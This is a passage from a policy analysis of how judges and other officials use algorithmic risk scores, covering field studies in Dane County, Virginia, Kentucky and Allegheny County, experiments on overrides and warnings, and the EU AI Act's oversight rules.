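The 70 percent figure doesn't show how much the PSA influenced judges. In the online experiment by Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi, participants agreed with a program on 72 percent of defendants before seeing its predictions. The Dane County figure should be compared with how often judges there made the recommended decision without seeing the recommendation. It also combines recommendations for release with recommendations for cash bail, so judges could have followed nearly all of one kind and rejected many of the other.

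The unchanged error rates don't prove that judges ignored the PSA either, since it could have improved some decisions and worsened as many others. If each group had half the cases and the outcome occurred in about 30 percent of them, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large effect on error rates, but it could have missed a small one.

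Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) also used the trial to compare the PSA's recommendations with the decisions of judges who hadn't seen them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the PSA had a higher false positive rate for reoffending than these judges, so judges who followed every recommendation would have imposed unnecessary cash bail on more people. Some defendants in this court were better off because judges were free to depart from the tool.

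Less rigorous studies suggest larger effects. Viljoen and colleagues pooled 22 observational studies and found that the odds of incarceration were 37 percent lower with a risk tool. A court that had been incarcerating half of its defendants would, at those odds, incarcerate 39 percent. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and the reviewers rated the strength of the evidence as low.

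### Longer sentences for high scores in Virginia

In July 2002, Virginia introduced a risk tool for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences whose recommended sentence under the state's guidelines was jail or prison. A prosecutor or probation officer adds up points for facts such as age, sex and past convictions. If the total is below a cutoff, they tick a box marked "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the cover sheet. This means probation or, for someone facing prison, possibly a shorter term in a local jail. If the total is above the cutoff, the box stays empty and the usual guidelines apply. Judges can find the exact score further back in the paperwork, but the paperwork doesn't include how often people with that score reoffend.

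Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared people just below the cutoff with people just above it. A point or two makes little difference to someone's risk, so a sudden jump in sentencing outcomes at the cutoff should come from whether the box was ticked. People just above the cutoff were six percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23 percent longer.

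Judges followed the recommendation for 44 percent of the people who received one. Based on the effect near the cutoff, most of those people would presumably have received a lighter sentence anyway. A tool's compliance rate can therefore be much higher than the share of decisions it changes.

To study people far from the cutoff, Stevenson and Doleac estimated the scores that defendants sentenced before the tool existed would have received. After the state adopted it, sentences fell by about 7 percent for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted scores and rose by about 10 percent for the fifth with the highest. The overall use of incarceration didn't change. Virginia had adopted the tool to divert low-risk people from prison, and the sheet included no recommendation to be stricter with anyone. Judges, or the prosecutors who negotiate most guilty pleas, seem to have counted an unchecked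 diversion box against the defendant.

Virginia also has a tool for sexual offences, which can only authorise longer sentences. Depending on the score, it raises the top of the recommended range by 50, 100 or 300 percent. People just above the lowest cutoff received sentences about 34 percent longer than people just below it. Yet average sentences for rape fell by about 24 percent after Virginia introduced the tool, so judges must have reduced sentences for people with low scores by more than they increased them for people with high scores.

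Stevenson and Doleac suspect, as several judges suggested to them, that a low score protects a judge from blame if someone she treated leniently commits another crime. The asymmetry in blame described earlier would then make low scores more influential than high ones for serious offences, because a judge who already fears releasing someone dangerous doesn't need a score to be strict but may need one to be lenient.

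### Why Virginia's judges departed from the tool

A judge might reject a recommendation because she can see that a person's risk is higher or lower than the tool suggests. Stevenson and Doleac looked for signs of this by building a second risk model from the defendants' records. Among people with the same official score, those with lower risk on the second model were no more likely to receive an alternative punishment.

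Age mattered much more. At the same score, people under 23 were six or seven percentage points more likely than older people to avoid the usual sentence. This was true even above the cutoff, where only 16 percent of people avoided the usual sentence. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because young people are less mature and so less to blame. Judges who wanted only to prevent crime would have no reason to favour young people, who reoffend more often. The chance of incarceration for people under 23 rose by four percentage points relative to older people, but it would have risen by 15 if judges had followed the tool completely.

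Some departures from the scores are harder to defend. Above the cutoff, judges were about three percentage points less likely to give an alternative punishment to black defendants than to white defendants with similar scores. A warning that leads judges to use more discretion could increase this difference, even if the warning is about racial bias in the tool.

Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the tool reduced reoffending. In the version published in 2024, they again reported no detectable gains in public safety and no reduction in incarceration.

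Judges also gave the tool less weight over time, without a warning from a court. The jump in sentences at the cutoff was largest in the first two years, and in most later periods it was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of low-risk people who received an alternative punishment fell from 45–50 percent in the early years to 35–40 percent later. Training and novelty may have made judges pay attention to the tool at first, or judges may have tried it and not found it useful.

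Garrett and Monahan (2020), in *Judging Risk*, found very large differences between judges in the state's sentencing data for the 2016 fiscal year.

| | Low risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| People assessed | 3,396 | 4,020 |
| Share given an alternative sentence | 42.2% | 23.4% |
| Lowest share for any judge | 7% | 0% |
| Highest share for any judge | 85% | 60% |

The two risk groups differed by 19 points, while the strictest and most lenient judges differed by 78 points for low-risk people and 60 for higher-risk people. Some of the extreme figures may come from judges with few cases. But a high-scoring defendant before one judge could have a better chance of an alternative sentence than a low-scoring defendant before another.

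Garrett and Monahan also surveyed all 161 of the state's felony judges, and 85 replied. Eight in ten thought that sentences for drug and property crimes should partly depend on the risk of reoffending. About half said they always or almost always considered the tool's result, and about a third relied mainly on their own experience. One judge wrote of paying very little attention to the worksheets and added, "I also don't go to psychics." New judges received two slides of training on the tool.

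Judges may also ignore a low score because they have nowhere to send the person. Seven in ten judges described local alternatives, such as drug treatment, as less than adequate. Garrett and Monahan found that judges used alternatives more in areas with more treatment available. Better information about the score would make little difference to judges who lack these alternatives.

### A recommendation without new information in Kentucky

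Kentucky has used a risk tool before trial since 1976. In the version used from March 2011, scores from 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high, according to the Minneapolis Fed. Judges who set bail received this information with no advice about what to do. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation not to require money bail from people with low or moderate scores.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction. After the change, judges had the same predictions but became 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to release people with low and moderate scores without money bail. Before the change, they had done this in about 31 percent of all cases.

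Some judges may have started looking at the risk level only after the law changed, in which case it would have been new information to them. To check this, Albright examined people arrested for misdemeanors who had no risk points. Judges can easily see that such people are low risk without a tool, but the share given bail without money still rose by 14 to 15 percentage points, from 66 percent. Most likely, judges followed the recommendation because the legislature would share the blame if someone they released was arrested again.

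Albright used the people with high scores, who received no recommendation, as the comparison group. The results therefore show how judges responded to official support for leniency, but can't show how much weight they gave a high score.

The recommendation raised the use of non-monetary bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but 9.4 for black defendants, so judges overrode it more often for black defendants. Stevenson, who had also studied Kentucky, told The Intercept (2020) that judges treated "moderate risk" as low risk for white defendants and as a sign of higher risk for black defendants.

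Albright's analysis suggests that most of the racial gap arose because judges in counties with many black defendants responded less to the recommendation in general. The gap shrank by 75 percent and was no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed for differences between judges. There was no consistent gap between black and white defendants with high scores before or after the change.

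Kentucky's judges rejected much of the recommended leniency. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that full compliance would have raised the release rate for people with low and moderate scores by 37 percentage points. The rate actually rose by four points, from 63 to 67 percent. Garrett and Monahan describe Stevenson's finding that by 2015, Kentucky's release rates had fallen below their level before the law.

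Judges in Chicago were even stricter. Garrett and Monahan cite a journalist's review of more than 1,500 cases from 2016, in which judges went against the risk tool 85 percent of the time. They set bail for 98 percent of people charged with possessing a gun, although the tool recommended it in about 5 percent of those cases. These defendants were at risk of a judge ignoring a low score, and a warning about the tool's limits would have given the judge another reason to ignore it.

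A defendant's wealth can also affect how judges use a tool. According to Stevenson and Doleac, risk information widened the gap in sentences between richer and poorer defendants in Skeem, Scurich and Monahan's experiment with 340 judges, possibly because it brought to mind negative stereotypes about poor people. The defendant in that experiment was fictional, however.

### Which overrides help

An override improves on the tool only if the judge has noticed something relevant that the tool missed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Angelova and colleagues (2025) that compared overrides by 62 bail judges with what would have happened if the judges had followed the algorithm. About nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most made overrides no better than random ones. The remaining tenth did better than the algorithm.

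The better judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or a violent charge against an adult. The weaker ones were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, which isn't a very good predictor of misconduct. Adding such details to a model of judges' decisions improved its predictions for the better judges and worsened them for the weaker ones, which suggests that the better judges used this information more consistently. The evidence about what distinguishes the better judges is tentative, though, because there were only 62 judges in total.

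Local knowledge can also justify an override. Kentucky's tool treated people without a permanent address as high risk on the assumption that they would miss court. A manager at the Bail Project, an organisation that helps people awaiting trial, told The Intercept that her homeless clients return to court with its help. A judge who knows that a man is getting this help has a good reason to give his high score less weight, but merely reading that the tool is imperfect does not provide one.

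Judges also make mistakes about high-risk people when they have no tool. In a study by Kleinberg and colleagues, summarised by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges released defendants with a 75 percent predicted risk, mainly of missing a court date, almost as often as those with a 48 percent risk. They were especially likely to release high-risk people whose current charge was minor. A high score could alert a judge to such a defendant, but a warning that made her discount the score would remove that benefit.

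### Call workers who noticed wrong scores

The best field evidence that people can discount a score in the right cases comes from child welfare. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has shown them a score from 1 to 20, based on the chance that someone will report the child again or the authorities will remove the child from home. If the score for removal is 18 or more, the case carries a "mandatory" label. A worker can still decide not to investigate, but only with a supervisor's approval.

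After the tool had been in use for some time, the county discovered that some scores were wrong because a technical fault had made database searches return zeros for facts that were on record. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and what they had done.

Workers rejected the mandatory label more often when it was wrong, even though no one had warned them about the fault and rejecting the label meant extra work. They investigated 66 percent of all cases that carried the label, but only 57 percent of those that carried it by mistake.

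Caseworkers still investigated more than half of the wrongly labelled cases. This isn't necessarily over-reliance, because a child whose correct score was 17 should not have had the label but might well have needed a visit. In this study, a wrong score is one that differs from what the tool should have calculated, which is not the same as a false positive.

The call workers were much better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of cases whose correct score was higher, compared with around 30 percent of the others. There was no such clear difference for scores that were too high, except in the highest range. After visiting the families, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15 percent of the others in that range. This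 suggests that the call workers were right to worry, although the decision to open a case is itself a human judgment.

The workers gave the tool some weight. Before they had it, they investigated 58 percent of the cases that would have qualified for the mandatory label. Afterwards they investigated 71 percent of such cases, while the share of all reports they investigated stayed at about 45 percent.

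De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers had learned the job before the tool existed and could still see the original records, including facts that the tool had wrongly counted as zero. The tool did not explain its scores. A list of the facts behind each score might have exposed the fault, but workers might also have trusted the list and stopped checking the records.

The Allegheny study is good evidence that trained staff can catch errors in the data, but most false positives may not involve such errors. A judge with only a presentence report and a COMPAS score may also have less information to check the score against than those staff had.

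Judges can also be selective in following recommendations, at least those from sentencing guidelines. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a Maryland study of cases in which someone had miscalculated the recommended sentence. Judges were more likely to accept a recommendation that was mistakenly lenient for a violent offence, and tended to discount one that was mistakenly harsh. The call workers, by contrast, were better at catching mistakes that made a case look less serious. Albright notes that recommendations that were too high and those that were too low both still affected the sentences people received.

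### Do officials rely on scores too much?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence "does not suggest over-reliance" by judges. Judges often override tools, the Dane County trial showed no significant effect on mistakes, and the influence of Virginia's tool declined over time. This decline especially counts against the fear that judges will come to rely on a tool as they get used to it.

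Frequent overrides are evidence against the idea that American judges generally defer to high scores, but they can't show that each judge gives the score the right weight. A judge who rejects 30 percent of a tool's recommendations may still be wrong to follow some of the other 70 percent. In Virginia, high scores led to longer sentences even though judges ignored many of the tool's recommendations.

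Critics who worry about over-reliance point to agencies where staff rarely change a tool's result. The best-known examples involve RisCanvi, which Catalonia's prison service uses to assess prisoners, and VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the danger to women who report violence by a partner. Staff reportedly change the result in about one case in twenty or fewer. Immigration officers in the United States have almost never overridden their tool when it recommended detention.

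High agreement rates like these can arise even when the tool has little influence. Suppose staff assess 1,000 prisoners and would have reached the same result as the tool in 950 cases without seeing its score. In the other 50 cases they disagree with the tool, keeping their own view in 30 and deferring to it in 20. The agency will report that staff accepted 97 percent of the tool's results, but the tool changed only 2 percent of staff decisions. Agreement will be especially common if most people are clearly low risk, or if staff and the tool rely on the same facts.

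An overall rate can also obscure how often staff reject high scores. If the tool rates 100 of the 1,000 prisoners as high risk and all 30 changes lower high scores, staff have rejected 30 percent of the high scores. If all 30 changes raise low scores, staff have accepted every high score. The agency would report the same 3 percent in both cases.

Some disagreement may not appear in the figures, because staff who fill in a questionnaire can change an answer to get the result they want, and the agency will record this as agreement. Stevenson and Doleac looked for signs of this in Virginia, such as an unusual number of scores just on one side of the cutoff, and found none. Such changes may be more common where the questions leave more room for interpretation.

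Workplace rules also affect whether staff follow scores. Someone who needs a supervisor's approval to reject a high score may follow it to save time or avoid trouble, even if she doesn't believe it. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, studied pretrial officers, who administer risk assessments before a judge sees the result, and traced their overrides to personal, professional and organisational pressures. An agency's override rate therefore reflects how easy it is to disagree as well as how much staff trust the tool. Requiring approval doesn't always produce deference, however. In Allegheny County, workers declined to investigate about a third of cases with the mandatory label.

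In the focus groups described earlier, people who used risk tools at work rejected full automation. This is some reason to doubt that prison staff who accept nearly every result have stopped using their own judgment, but it is easier to defend human judgment in a focus group than to exercise it after dozens of assessments in a month. To measure how much the tools influence staff at these agencies, researchers would need to record what staff decide before they see the score, or withhold the score in some cases, as in Dane County.

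### The missing study of Wisconsin's sentences

No published field study appears to compare Wisconsin's sentences before and after July 2016, when the state supreme court ordered warnings to accompany COMPAS reports at sentencing. The Dane County experiment was also in Wisconsin, but it tested the PSA in pretrial decisions.

A researcher with access to the scores could adapt the method used in Virginia and compare the sentences of people with a COMPAS score of 7, the top of the medium band, with those of people with an 8. If the warnings reduced the weight judges gave to the word "high", the difference should have narrowed after July 2016.

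Virginia's judges gave their tool less weight over time without any warning, so the researcher would also need a comparison state that used COMPAS throughout without warnings. Even then, a smaller difference after 2016 could come from the warnings, from the limits the Wisconsin court placed at the same time on how judges may use the scores, or from the national attention the case attracted. Separating these causes would require some judges to receive the warnings and others not to.

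## Changes to procedure that might do what warnings do not

A warning is meant to change how a judge thinks about a score, but it leaves her task the same. A court could instead change the task by controlling when or whether she sees the score, or what she has to write before she acts on it. Most tests of these changes used online volunteers, and some proposals have not been tested.

### Recording an estimate before seeing the score

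One option is for the judge to read the file without the score and write down her estimate of the risk. She then sees the score and may revise her estimate, but the first stays on record. If scores influence judges through anchoring, this should weaken the effect, because she forms a view before seeing a number that could lead her to look for signs of danger. *A Forensic Science-Based Model* (2025) proposes similarly controlling the order in which mental health experts see information when they evaluate people for courts. It argues that experts need such outside structures because being aware of their own biases isn't enough.

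The most direct test with risk scores found the opposite of what anchoring predicts. In *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton asked 531 people on Mechanical Turk to estimate how likely Pennsylvania offenders were to be rearrested within three years. About half saw each offender's profile together with a tool's estimate. The others gave their own estimate first, then saw the tool's and could revise theirs.

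People who recorded their own estimate before seeing the tool's started an average of 18.8 percentage points away from it and ended 13.3 points away. People who saw the tool's estimate from the start ended farther from it, at 16.1 points. Recording an estimate first made no difference to accuracy, which was between 57 and 58 percent in both groups, compared with about 66 percent for the tool. The two groups' yes-or-no predictions also differed from the tool's equally often.

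People who recorded their own risk estimates before seeing the tool's said they had revised them in 59 percent of cases, compared with 36 percent for those who hadn't recorded estimates first. Someone who has written "70 percent" and then reads "40 percent" can see exactly how far apart the two figures are, and may take the chance to revise as a hint that she should. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that recording made people more aware of the tool's influence, but if so, the awareness didn't reduce that influence.

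In an earlier, more encouraging experiment by Green and Chen, people who recorded their own estimate first made the most accurate predictions. But Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, reanalyzed the data and found that people's first estimates had been more accurate than the algorithm's in 36 percent of cases. In about a third of those cases, seeing the algorithm's estimate made people less accurate. Recording a judgment first doesn't seem to make warnings more effective either, because Engel and Grgić-Hlača's warnings didn't change bail decisions, whether or not participants had already made one.

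The procedure added only about eight seconds per case in the Pennsylvania experiment. A judge would need longer, and someone would have to separate the score from the rest of the presentence report. A more serious objection is that a judge who has committed herself to a harsh view may resist a low score as well as a high one.

Recording an estimate before seeing the score may be more useful as evidence. Judge Horne said that Loomis's sentence would have been exactly the same without the COMPAS scores, and the appeal court had no way to check. It could have checked if he had written a dated estimate before he saw them. Agencies whose staff almost never change a tool's result could also find out how often the staff had reached the same result before seeing it. Nobody appears to have tested whether judges write honest estimates when they know that an appeal court may read them.

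### Showing the score only when it is likely to help

Noti and Chen tested a system that decides case by case whether to show the score. The person first estimates the risk that a defendant will break the terms of his release. A program then uses that estimate, the algorithm's estimate and the facts of the case to determine whether the algorithm's estimate is likely to be better, and shows it only if so. The researchers trained the program on 6,250 predictions that 250 people had made in an earlier experiment.

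They compared this with other arrangements in an experiment with 1,096 people on Mechanical Turk, who each assessed 50 defendants. The program showed the score in 37 percent of cases and chose correctly whether to show it 74 percent of the time. For the error rates in the table, an estimate above 30 percent counts as high risk.

| | Never shown | Always shown | Shown at random | Shown selectively |
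|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 52.6% | 38.0% | 39.4% | 22.9% |
| False negative rate | 36.3% | 41.8% | 43.6% | 51.4% |
| Average movement towards a score that was shown | – | 32% | 77% | 81% |

No warning in the earlier experiments came close to reducing the false positive rate by 15 points. But with selective display, people also missed more of the defendants who broke the terms. In Noti and Chen's data, 32.6 percent of defendants broke them. Among 1,000 defendants with that violation rate, selective display would spare about 102 people a wrong high-risk rating and miss about 31 more violators than constant display. A court should prefer selective display only if it considers a missed violation less than about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm. Chouldechova cites estimates of this ratio from 2.6 to more than 15, so many courts would reject selective display, although some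 of these violations were only missed court dates.

When scores were shown selectively, people gave each score they saw much more weight, which Noti and Chen call a scarcity effect. Selective display therefore doesn't reduce the weight people give to scores in general. The choice of cases could explain part of the gap in the table, but the effect also appeared among people who saw scores at random. Those who saw them less often followed them more closely. It is only a guess, but if people react to warnings in the same way, a notice on every COMPAS report is a poor design and a rare notice might work better.

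Constant display also led people to imitate the algorithm in their own first estimates. The algorithm never estimated a risk of zero, and people who always saw its estimates almost stopped doing so too. People who never saw the algorithm chose zero in about one case in ten and were unusually accurate when they did. This imitation also affects the procedure of recording an estimate first, because after a few hundred cases a judge's "independent" estimate might come partly from memory of earlier scores.

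When people always saw the algorithm's score, there was a racial difference in how far they moved towards it. Selective display also removed this difference. But Fogliato and colleagues looked for the same difference in their own experiment and didn't find it, so it isn't a stable finding.

To copy this system, a court would need thousands of its judges' own estimates, matched with what the defendants did after release. It would have no such outcomes for people the judges detained. It would also have to accept that a program selects which evidence a judge sees. A defence lawyer could reasonably ask for the score the program withheld, and a judge who sees no score can infer that the program detected little error in her estimate.

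### Prompts that make people think first

Designers can also interrupt people before they accept a system's advice. These interruptions are called cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to safety practices in medicine and aviation, such as checklists and the rule that a doctor must consider a second diagnosis before settling on the first.

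In the best-known experiment, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), people saw photographs of meals and were asked to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested which ingredient to replace and explained why, and it was right three times out of four. Some people saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to click a button to see it, wait 30 seconds for it, or answer the question themselves first. The analysis covered 199 people and found no significant differences between these three forcing designs, so the table combines them.

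| Choice of ingredient to replace | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Making people wait to see the AI's suggestion cut the share who followed wrong advice by 16 percentage points. They still did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. Because overall accuracy barely changed, they must also have done slightly worse when the AI was right. Their accuracy on those questions works out to about 67 percent, compared with 72 percent for people who saw the suggestion immediately.

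That is still a better result than the graphical warnings produced, because people's reliance on bad advice fell more than their reliance on good advice. But people who paused in this task could spot the AI's mistakes, because it had overlooked an ingredient that anyone could see in the photograph. A judge who waits 30 seconds before reading a high score won't find anything in the file that proves the score wrong.

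In other settings, forcing prompts may backfire. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that in some studies, people given forcing prompts showed more automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output uncritically. It also mentions alert fatigue among doctors, who see so many prompts that they stop reading them. A judge with forty bail hearings in a morning could easily stop reading them too.

*Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that the prompts in the meal experiment most helped people who already tended to reason carefully, and who may therefore need them least. It also reports that participants disliked the interruptions. A researcher quoted in the article thinks legal and medical professionals may tolerate them better, which is plausible but unproven. Participants in the meal experiment gave higher ratings to designs that left them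 doing worse when the advice was wrong, so a court shouldn't choose a prompt by asking judges which one they prefer.

### Withholding the word "high"

A jurisdiction could use a tool only to identify people for release, diversion or services, and show the judge no results for anyone else. Nobody could then use a high score as an argument for detention.

Kentucky came close to this when it recommended release without money bail for people with low and moderate scores and made no recommendation for people with high scores. But judges could still see the high scores, and Albright's results don't show whether the policy left people with those scores worse off.

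A tool that only recommends leniency might still lead to harsher sentences for people with high scores. Virginia used such a tool in drug, theft and fraud cases, and sentences rose for the people with the highest predicted scores, apparently because courts treated the lack of a recommendation as a bad sign.

They had some reason to. In the earlier example, 300 of 1,000 defendants will reoffend, and the tool gives a high score to 390 people, of whom 180 reoffend. Suppose the court sends judges a notice only for the other 610. A judge who knows the rule and gets no notice can work out that the defendant is one of the 390 and so has a 46 percent risk of reoffending, just as if the report had said "high".

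The court could weaken this signal by assessing only half of the defendants, chosen at random. The people without a notice would then include 500 who had not been assessed and 195 with high scores. Their average risk would be 35 percent, not far above the general rate of 30 percent. But 305 people who would have qualified for a notice would not get one, which is a serious drawback if the notices help people go home. No court appears to have tried this.

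Another option is for the system to provide information without recommending a decision. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to someone in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions showed no racial or religious bias. When a biased system recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same kind of system only added a descriptive flag, their decisions stayed unbiased.

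For a court, this finding supports separating the score from any recommendation to detain, just as some researchers favour giving percentages instead of labels. However, people kept their original decisions when they saw a flag, which was an improvement only because those decisions had been unbiased and the system was biased. If a tool predicts better than the judge, a format that leaves her decisions unchanged also wastes the tool's good predictions.

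An agency that used risk scores only to allocate services would need a separate assessment of who would benefit from each service. A risk score estimates how likely someone is to be arrested again, not whether they would benefit from drug treatment or help with housing. The agency would also need enough places in the programmes, and many of Virginia's judges said there were too few.

### Written reasons for following a score

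Some agencies make it harder to depart from a tool than to follow it. Allegheny County, for example, requires a supervisor's approval for departures. Sentencing guidelines can have the same effect. Fogliato and colleagues note that judges in Pennsylvania have to justify a sentence in writing only if it falls outside the recommended range. A tired official who wants to finish the day's cases therefore has a reason to follow the recommendation.

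Requiring judges to give written reasons whether they follow the score or depart from it would remove that incentive. A judge who detained someone with a high score would have to explain why his circumstances justified detention, just as she would have to explain releasing him. *Loomis* already requires part of this, since the judge must name factors other than the score that independently support the sentence.

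Nobody appears to have tested this two-way rule with risk scores, and the closest evidence is mixed. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* lists asking people for their reasons among the methods that have reduced over-reliance on AI. But in a study by Pantazi and colleagues, telling students that they would have to explain their judgments on camera did not detectably reduce the influence of false evidence.

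Another weakness of the rule is that reasons for following a high score are easy to find. A judge who detains the 21-year-old from the earlier example can cite his pending charge, his conviction and his missed court date, which are all true but already counted in his score. The judge would have written a full paragraph without considering whether the score was wrong for him. A stricter rule could require judges to give at least one reason that the tool had not already counted, along with the strongest reason for doubting the score. The first requirement would discourage double counting, and the second resembles listing reasons why an anchor might be wrong. This stricter rule has not been tested either.

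Writing reasons takes time that busy courts may not have. In litigation over cash bail in Harris County, Texas, the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit thought it too burdensome to make judges write their reasons every time they denied release. Judges under pressure would probably use stock paragraphs, and one about a high score could become as empty as the Wisconsin notice. A court could limit the burden by requiring reasons only when someone with a high score would lose their liberty.

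### What the EU AI Act relies on

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the most detailed law on systems of this kind. It relies heavily on informing people but also bans some practices. Four of its articles matter most for risk scores.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or assessing their personality traits. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime when that assessment already rests on objective facts. The Act also lists some tools for predicting reoffending as "high-risk", which means agencies may use them under certain conditions.

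Article 13 sets one of those conditions. The developer must supply instructions that state the system's level of accuracy and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups. These instructions go to the organisation that uses the system, and the article doesn't require anyone to show the information to the defendant.

Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard or reverse the output and can "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 86 gives people the right to an explanation from the organisation that used such a system if the resulting decision has legal or similarly serious effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements.

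Most of these duties do not yet apply. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for listed high-risk uses, including law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says the delay covers most of the high-risk duties in Chapter III, which contains Articles 13 and 14. The ban on predicting crime solely from profiling has applied since February 2025, and *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide, confirms that the amendment withdrew nothing already in force. It is less clear whether the delay covers Article 86, which is in a different chapter but depends on the list of high-risk uses.

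Some tools may be exempt from these duties. The Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and this may not include a simple points table that a clerk could add up by hand. If the Spanish tools RisCanvi and VioGén are covered, their operators will have to show that staff who change about one result in twenty are able to oversee them.

### Awareness, and the right to contest a score

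Critics of human oversight argue that laws like this rely on an ability people have not shown. Noti and Chen point out that anyone who works with an imperfect algorithm is in effect expected to monitor it, and that a large body of research finds people bad at judging when to override one. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* made a similar case against the Wisconsin court's reliance on judicial discretion. Neither work is about the final text of Article 14, but the objection applies to it directly. The article relies on people who know about automation bias to resist it, but Engel and Grgić-Hlača's participants made the same bail decisions after reading the court's cautions.

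Vicente and Matute's *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in a medical setting in which warnings reduced the influence of a biased AI on people's decisions. In one experiment, people read what percentage of the AI's recommendations were wrong, and emphasising the risk of error worked better than emphasising accuracy. The participants were not making bail decisions and did not fear blame for releasing someone dangerous, but the results still count against the claim that warnings never work. A developer writing instructions under Article 13 could state the error rate as well as the accuracy at no extra cost.

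Article 14 also allows for more than a notice, because it requires a design that makes oversight possible. A developer could try to meet that requirement by hiding the score until an official has recorded an estimate. The wording of the article will probably matter less than whether regulators ask for evidence that a design works or accept a paragraph about automation bias in the manual.

Defenders of disclosure can reply that information about a score helps the defendant exercise his right to contest the case against him and to appeal, even if it doesn't make judges more sceptical of scores in general. If the 21-year-old's lawyer learns that his score includes points for a charge the prosecutor has since dropped, she can have the score corrected. An error rate can help an expert witness challenge the tool, and a written record of the score's role gives an appeal court something to review.

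This argument is weak for some disclosures and strongest for an explanation of the individual score, provided the explanation arrives before the decision. Article 86 gives a right to an explanation of a decision already taken, which helps with an appeal but may come too late for a man who has spent a month in jail. The argument also depends on a lawyer having time to check the facts, and many bail hearings last only minutes. Most people with wrong high scores may have no error in their records to contest.

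The Wisconsin notice is of very little use to a defendant, because none of its cautions helps him show that his own score is wrong. A duty on officials to stay aware of their own bias is even less useful to him, because he can't check whether they are aware of it or appeal if they aren't.
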